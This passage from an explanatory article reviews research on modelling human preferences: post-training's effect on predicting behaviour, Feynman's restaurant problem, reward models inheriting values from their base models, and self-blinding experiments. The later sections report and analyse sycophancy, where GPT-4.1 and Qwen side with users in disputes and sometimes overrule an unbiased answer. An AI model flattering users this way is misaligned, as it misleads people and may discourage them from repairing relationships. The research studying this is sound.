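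The gap also varied by subject. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports the study's average gaps as 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for experiments on language. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving at predicting people.

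Overconfidence can't be the whole reason the post-trained models did worse. A model that gives 99% to the most common response will score badly whenever someone chooses differently, but it should still identify the most common response as often as it did before post-training. The post-trained models identified it less often.

Telling the models about each participant's age, nationality, education and so on made almost no difference to their predictions. Further training on earlier psychology experiments did help one model, Centaur, which improved by an average d of 0.28 on tasks outside that training. So whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on what developers train it to do.

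*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. It compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games with a single round, however, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and in choices between lotteries it was better about twice as often.

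Shapira and colleagues think post-training pushes predictions toward what people ought to do. This makes predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as theory recommends, but not after several rounds of a game, when they may be retaliating for an earlier insult. Post-trained models also did better in the first round of the longer games, before there was anything to retaliate for. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models did worse in every domain, perhaps partly because the transcripts in their study usually include a participant's earlier responses. The two studies also use different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

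Neither study isolates the effect of reward models, since post-training usually includes other methods too. The results matter for anyone who wants to use a language model as the model of human decision making that Christian said was missing, because a base model is often a better place to start than the more convenient chatbot built from it.

### Feynman's restaurant problem

Another way to improve models of human choice is to study a decision simple enough that we know the best answer. In the late 1970s the physicist Richard Feynman was having lunch at a Thai restaurant in Glendale, California, with his friend Ralph Leighton, who could not decide whether to order his favorite dish, ginger chicken, or try something new. Feynman turned the question into a math problem and solved it, but never published the solution.

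Leighton kept the handwritten notes, which defined and solved the problem together and were very hard to read. Gottlieb's *Feynman's restaurant problem* (2004) sets out his own version, in which a diner learns only whether a new dish is the best so far. In 2013, while researching *Algorithms to Live By* with Christian, Tom Griffiths worked out what the notes meant. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) published the proof and the experiment in *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*.

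Their version uses restaurants instead of dishes. You are in a city for a fixed number of nights and eat out every night. Each restaurant has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and you learn it exactly on your first visit. Each night you either try a new restaurant or return to the best one so far, and you want the highest total quality.

Suppose n nights remain, counting tonight, and your best restaurant so far has quality b. Going back every night earns nb. Trying a new one earns 1/2 on average tonight, and afterwards you can return to whichever of the two is better, which has an average quality of (1 + b²)/2. You should be indifferent when

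nb = 1/2 + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2

Solving for b gives Feynman's threshold:

tₙ = √n / (√n + 1)

Christian and colleagues proved that the optimal rule is to go back every night to the best restaurant found so far if its quality is above a threshold, and otherwise to try a new one. The threshold is 0.84 with 28 nights left, 0.73 with seven and 0.5 on the last night, when a new restaurant is worth only its average quality. It falls slowly at first and then quickly, because a good discovery is worth less when there is little time left to enjoy it. Christian and colleagues also derived thresholds for three other distributions of quality, and found that it is best to be pickier when exceptional restaurants are more common.

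They then gave the problem to 2,520 people in the United States. Participants had 7, 14 or 28 nights and could earn a bonus based on their total score. Each person first saw 84 sample ratings from one of the four distributions, then played once, so the results show what people do without practice.

Most people would find a good restaurant early and stop exploring, which reveals little about their standards later on. The researchers therefore secretly limited the quality of new restaurants for part of the stay in most conditions. They estimated people's thresholds with the formula

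P(return) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(b − t)))

where t is the threshold and β measures how consistently people follow it. This is the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a threshold in place of the other response's score. But the threshold changes as time runs out, so the same restaurant can be good enough on Friday and not on Monday.

People lowered their standards in a straight line rather than along Feynman's curve. They based their standards on the proportion of nights remaining, while the optimal rule depends only on the number. The line had the same slope in all twelve combinations of distribution and length of stay, but people set it higher or lower depending on the distribution, much as the optimal rule does. Christian said in *Solving Feynman’s Formula for Eating Well, Parking Your Car* (Nautilus) that this simple strategy does about 90% as well as the optimal one.

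The straight line did not capture people's habit, in the first few nights, of exploring even after finding an excellent restaurant. Christian suspects that they didn't fully believe what the researchers had told them about the ratings, which would make further exploration sensible. Inexperience is another possibility, because earlier studies that let people play many times did not find this habit. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

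Real diners also get bored, and restaurants have bad nights. Christian acknowledged in Scientific American's *How math can help you decide what to order for dinner* that the problem leaves out boredom. Such simplifications make the exact thresholds a poor guide to choosing a restaurant, but they remove many other reasons someone might try a new place, so the remaining departures from the optimal rule are easier to interpret.

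Those departures can mislead a machine that learns preferences by watching people. Suppose someone on a seven-night stay would rate the first night's restaurant 80 out of 100, but tries a different one on the second night. With six nights left, Feynman's threshold is 71, so a machine that assumes optimal choices will infer that the first restaurant scored below 71. A machine that accounts for people exploring too much at the start would be less likely to make that inference.

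## Experiments on inherited values and on ignoring information

For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and six colleagues first tested the ten public reward models from the 2025 study on many more prompts. They then trained pairs of reward models that differed only in their base model.

### Agency and communion

The team measured two dimensions of value from psychology. Agency covers individual achievement and freedom, with words like "success" and "skills". Communion covers relationships with others, with words like "love" and "friends". They took nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure these dimensions and scored them as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts were rewordings of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half were about the worst thing.

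On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43.

These preferences are relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens on average. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

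A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. Llama models ranked words about authority higher on the positive prompts, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but the same differences appeared on the negative prompts. A model may therefore favor a word like "loyalty" whether the prompt asks for the best thing or the worst.

The 54 prompts are also weaker evidence than 54 different questions would be, because they all reword the same two questions. They show that the result doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but the sample is still ten models.

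### The implicit reward

The same split appeared in the underlying language models. When naming the greatest thing, Llama 3.2 gave relatively higher probabilities to agency nouns, and Gemma 2 to communion nouns. This happened both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The difference therefore seems to begin before post-training.

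To compare the two models across their whole shared vocabulary, the team treated the difference between them as a reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 1, ideal training gives each response a new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward)

We can also work backward from the probabilities to the reward. Let p be the probability that Gemma gives a token and q the probability that Llama gives it. Up to a constant that is the same for every token, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama on that prompt is

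log q − log p

Nobody trained this reward model, which is why researchers call it implicit. Any two language models with the same vocabulary define one.

The formula has a practical flaw, which is that it gives huge scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

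Here is how the two formulas treat a likely token and a very unlikely one, with invented probabilities:

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Very unlikely | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

Llama is twice as likely as Gemma to give the first answer, a difference a user would notice. It is ten thousand times as likely as Gemma to give the second, but would still do so only once in a hundred million tries. The plain formula scores the second answer 13 times higher than the first, while the weighted formula gives it a negligible score.

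To check the weighting, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared the copy with the original to look for those words. The weighted score ranked all ten at the top. Three of the seven alternatives did too, and one of those three did equally well in a harder version of the test. The researchers chose the weighted score partly because swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

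With Gemma as the starting point and Llama as the target, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" came second to last, just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size. However, only the unweighted formula gives the reward that would turn one model into the other, so the weighted scores are better understood as a list of the models' most noticeable differences.

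### Training on the same comparisons

For the training experiment, the team built reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with the same settings and comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't explain a lasting difference between the two models.

The first collection, Skywork, contained about 77,000 comparisons. The researchers ran an exhaustive token search after every 1,000 training steps and found that the gap in agency and communion was widest at the start. During training, the Gemma model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for words like "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained between them.

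The team then trained further pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more than the Gemma models did. Their gap did not narrow at all on Skywork, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained at 106,000 comparisons.

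*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* calls the effect "surprisingly durable" in its abstract. That fits the Qwen result and the results with 77,000 comparisons, a realistic amount for a public reward model, but it is too strong for Llama and Gemma at 106,000. The team used at most an eighth of the second collection, which holds about 850,000 comparisons, and the rest might have closed the Qwen gap as well.

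The training method may also have helped the gap last. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This common method takes less compute than full training, but it may keep a reward model closer to its base. A general collection of comparisons probably also contains few that set freedom against friendship, and without such comparisons, a reward model's preference between the two can come only from its earlier training.

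Christian and colleagues also point to a large gap in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It could easily preserve the base model's values too, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### From reward models to chatbots

The team did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so we don't know how much of an inherited value would reach users. The closest experiment is in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen and Llama chatbots on two collections of feedback. The researchers measured how each chatbot balanced honesty against kindness in situations like telling someone their cake was bad. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training,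 and the differences between Qwen and Llama never disappeared.

This looks like the same phenomenon, but it doesn't show what the reward model contributes. Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model for every chatbot they trained with a separate one, so the lasting differences came from the chatbots' own base models. Testing the reward model's effect would require training one chatbot twice, with reward models built on different base models.

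Such a test would need careful controls, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a chatbot performs significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different base model. Developers can avoid this by using the same base model for both, but then the chatbot and the reward model start out with similar values, so the reward model is less likely to correct the chatbot's values.

One study gives some reason to expect a small effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on subjects such as immigration during post-training. Most of the change happened early, while the models were learning to imitate example responses, and later training on preferences rarely altered the positions they had reached. The preferred and rejected responses usually took much the same position, so the models could learn little about values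 from comparing them. When the researchers built pairs of responses that clearly differed in values, the models' positions did change. An inherited bias is therefore likely to matter most when a chatbot's possible responses differ only in values.

### Hiding race and gender

Information in a prompt can also bias a model. A fair decision about a job applicant may require ignoring the applicant's race, and someone who has already seen it has to guess what they would have decided without knowing it. A language model doesn't have to guess, because a fresh copy of it can answer the same question with the race removed.

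Christian and the psychologist Matan Mazor use the term "self-blinding" for letting a model consult a fresh copy of itself that has not seen the biasing information. Christian lists their paper in the *publications* feed on his website as *Self-blinding and counterfactual self-simulation mitigate biases and sycophancy in large language models* (2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both far behind the leading models of late 2026. The models had to answer in one word, so the results don't cover models that reason in writing before answering.

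The first experiment used 520 prompts describing 65 decisions, such as whether to award a scholarship or give someone priority for a kidney transplant, with the person's race and gender varied. Christian and Mazor adapted them from a dataset that Alex Tamkin and colleagues had built at Anthropic. In 91% of that dataset's groups of prompts that should have differed only in race, other wording differed too. For example, one version called a 60-year-old military recruit "young" and another called the same recruit "elderly". Christian and Mazor replaced the prompts with templates in which only the race, the gender and the matching pronouns changed.

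They measured answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A value of 0 means even odds, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. By default, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 logits from those of a copy that had not seen the person's race or gender. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without that information, the difference grew to 9.24.

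If the blinded copy was evenly divided, a shift of 3.85 logits gives odds of 47 to 1, and a shift of 9.24 gives odds of more than 10,000 to 1. But if the copy was already almost certain, a shift in the same direction doesn't change the decision. The average also counts shifts that are the same for every race and gender. So the increase shows that GPT-4.1 was bad at predicting its own blinded answer, but it doesn't show that the model discriminated more.

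People can be quite good at a related task, pretending not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as real players, and other people could not tell pretenders from real players. This doesn't show that people would beat GPT-4.1 at the harder task of removing one's own racial bias, because success at that is much harder to check than a convincing game of Hangman.

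When Christian and Mazor supplied the blinded copy's answer, both models overwhelmingly adopted it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. This result is partly built into the setup, since a model that adopts the blinded answer will agree with it. An employer who knows what to hide could skip the first model and use the blinded copy alone. Consulting a copy is more useful when nobody has worked out in advance which facts to remove.

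### Disputes told from both sides

The second experiment was about sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote up 60 disputes, over things like shared housing, loans and inheritance, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. Each dispute had four versions, which differed only in which party was labelled as the user and whose account came first, for a total of 240 prompts.

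This kind of sycophancy can do more harm than giving a wrong verdict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) included a randomized experiment in which 804 people considered conflicts where the consensus was that they were in the wrong. The concern is that people become less willing to repair the relationship when a chatbot takes their side.

Christian and Mazor measured how much a model's support for a position rose when the user held that position. The average rise was 9.34 logits for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. When GPT-4.1 otherwise had no preference in a dispute, a rise of 9.34 logits means odds of about 107 to 1 in favor of the user, whichever side the user was on. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, which the average doesn't show.

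Instructions did not reliably fix the bias. Qwen's average stayed above 11 logits whatever the researchers told it. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias without removing it. Telling it not to be sycophantic changed the average to −5.94, biasing it against users. *SWAY* (2026), which measured how models respond to a user's apparent certainty, found that a similar instruction can increase sycophancy. Such instructions are hard to rely on because these two results go in opposite directions.

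Access to a blinded copy, which saw the parties only as random letters, worked better than any instruction. But some bias toward the user remained, and the researchers had written the blinded prompts themselves. When the models could decide whether to consult a copy, Qwen almost never did in the disputes, although it often had in the race and gender experiment. Christian and Mazor call such consultations rare for both models, but their appendix gives GPT-4.1's rate as roughly 20 to 70%, depending on the instruction. GPT-4.1 often left out information that the copy needed.

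### Whether the models knew

GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer in 83% of cases when it favored the user and in 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had an unbiased answer in front of them and overruled it. (Their figures for Qwen can't all be right. They give 94% and 89% for the two kinds of case but 85% overall, and an overall rate has to lie between the two.)

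GPT-4.1 overruled the blinded copy in 24% of cases when that helped the user and in 17% when it hurt the user, so favoring the user doesn't explain most of its overruling. The difference was statistically significant under two of the three instructions, but not when the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, the instruction under which favoring the user would look most deliberate.

A slight bias in the model's judgment could produce the gap. Suppose the model already leans toward the user by 0.22 logits, which would turn an even choice into a 55% one, and the blinded answer moves its odds by 1.37 logits in whichever direction the answer points. The model will then follow a favorable answer 83% of the time and an unfavorable one 76% of the time. A person slightly swayed by a friend's story could behave the same way while trying to be fair.

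Research on how models treat advice partly supports this explanation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models about the latitudes of cities and then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. So models can stick to an earlier answer even when there is no user to please. The support is only partial because GPT-4.1 had not yet stated a view of its own. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them, which should have made GPT-4.1 more likely to accept an unfavorable answer.

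The bias may also arise before the model has reached a verdict to overrule. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated opinion enters a model's processing early and distorts how it retrieves the answer. They studied agreement at the expense of factual accuracy, so disputes may be different.

A more mundane possible explanation is the wording of the answers. The blinded copy replied with a letter, which GPT-4.1 had to match to a party before answering "You" or "Them". If GPT-4.1 made mistakes in matching and mildly preferred the word "You", the results would look like sycophancy.

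*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter test of knowledge, counting agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. The disputes have no established right answers, so the blinded reply shows what GPT-4.1 would otherwise have said, not what it knew to be right. Researchers could come closer to testing knowledge by asking the model which party an impartial judge would favor, and then whose side it takes. If it named the other party and still sided with the user, the word "knowingly" would be much easier to defend.

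Self-blinding makes such cases easier to find, whatever the model knew. The prompt to the copy and the copy's reply are ordinary text, so anyone with access to the record can see what the model left out of the prompt, what the copy answered and whether the model followed that answer.

### When fairness requires knowing

Christian and Mazor point out that fairness sometimes depends on knowing a fact instead of hiding it. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that doesn't know a person's gender can't correctly tell them whether the draft applies to them. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when to treat groups differently, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at this.

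Similarly, a model can judge who is right in a dispute without being told which party is the user, but it needs that information to advise the user to apologize.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often recognize relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Models did better on four benchmarks when asked to identify the relevant differences before deciding. Self-blinding also requires this step, because a model has to work out which facts are relevant before it can choose what to hide from its copy. Christian and Mazor did this step for the models in their main experiments, and GPT-4.1 often did it badly when it wrote its own prompts.
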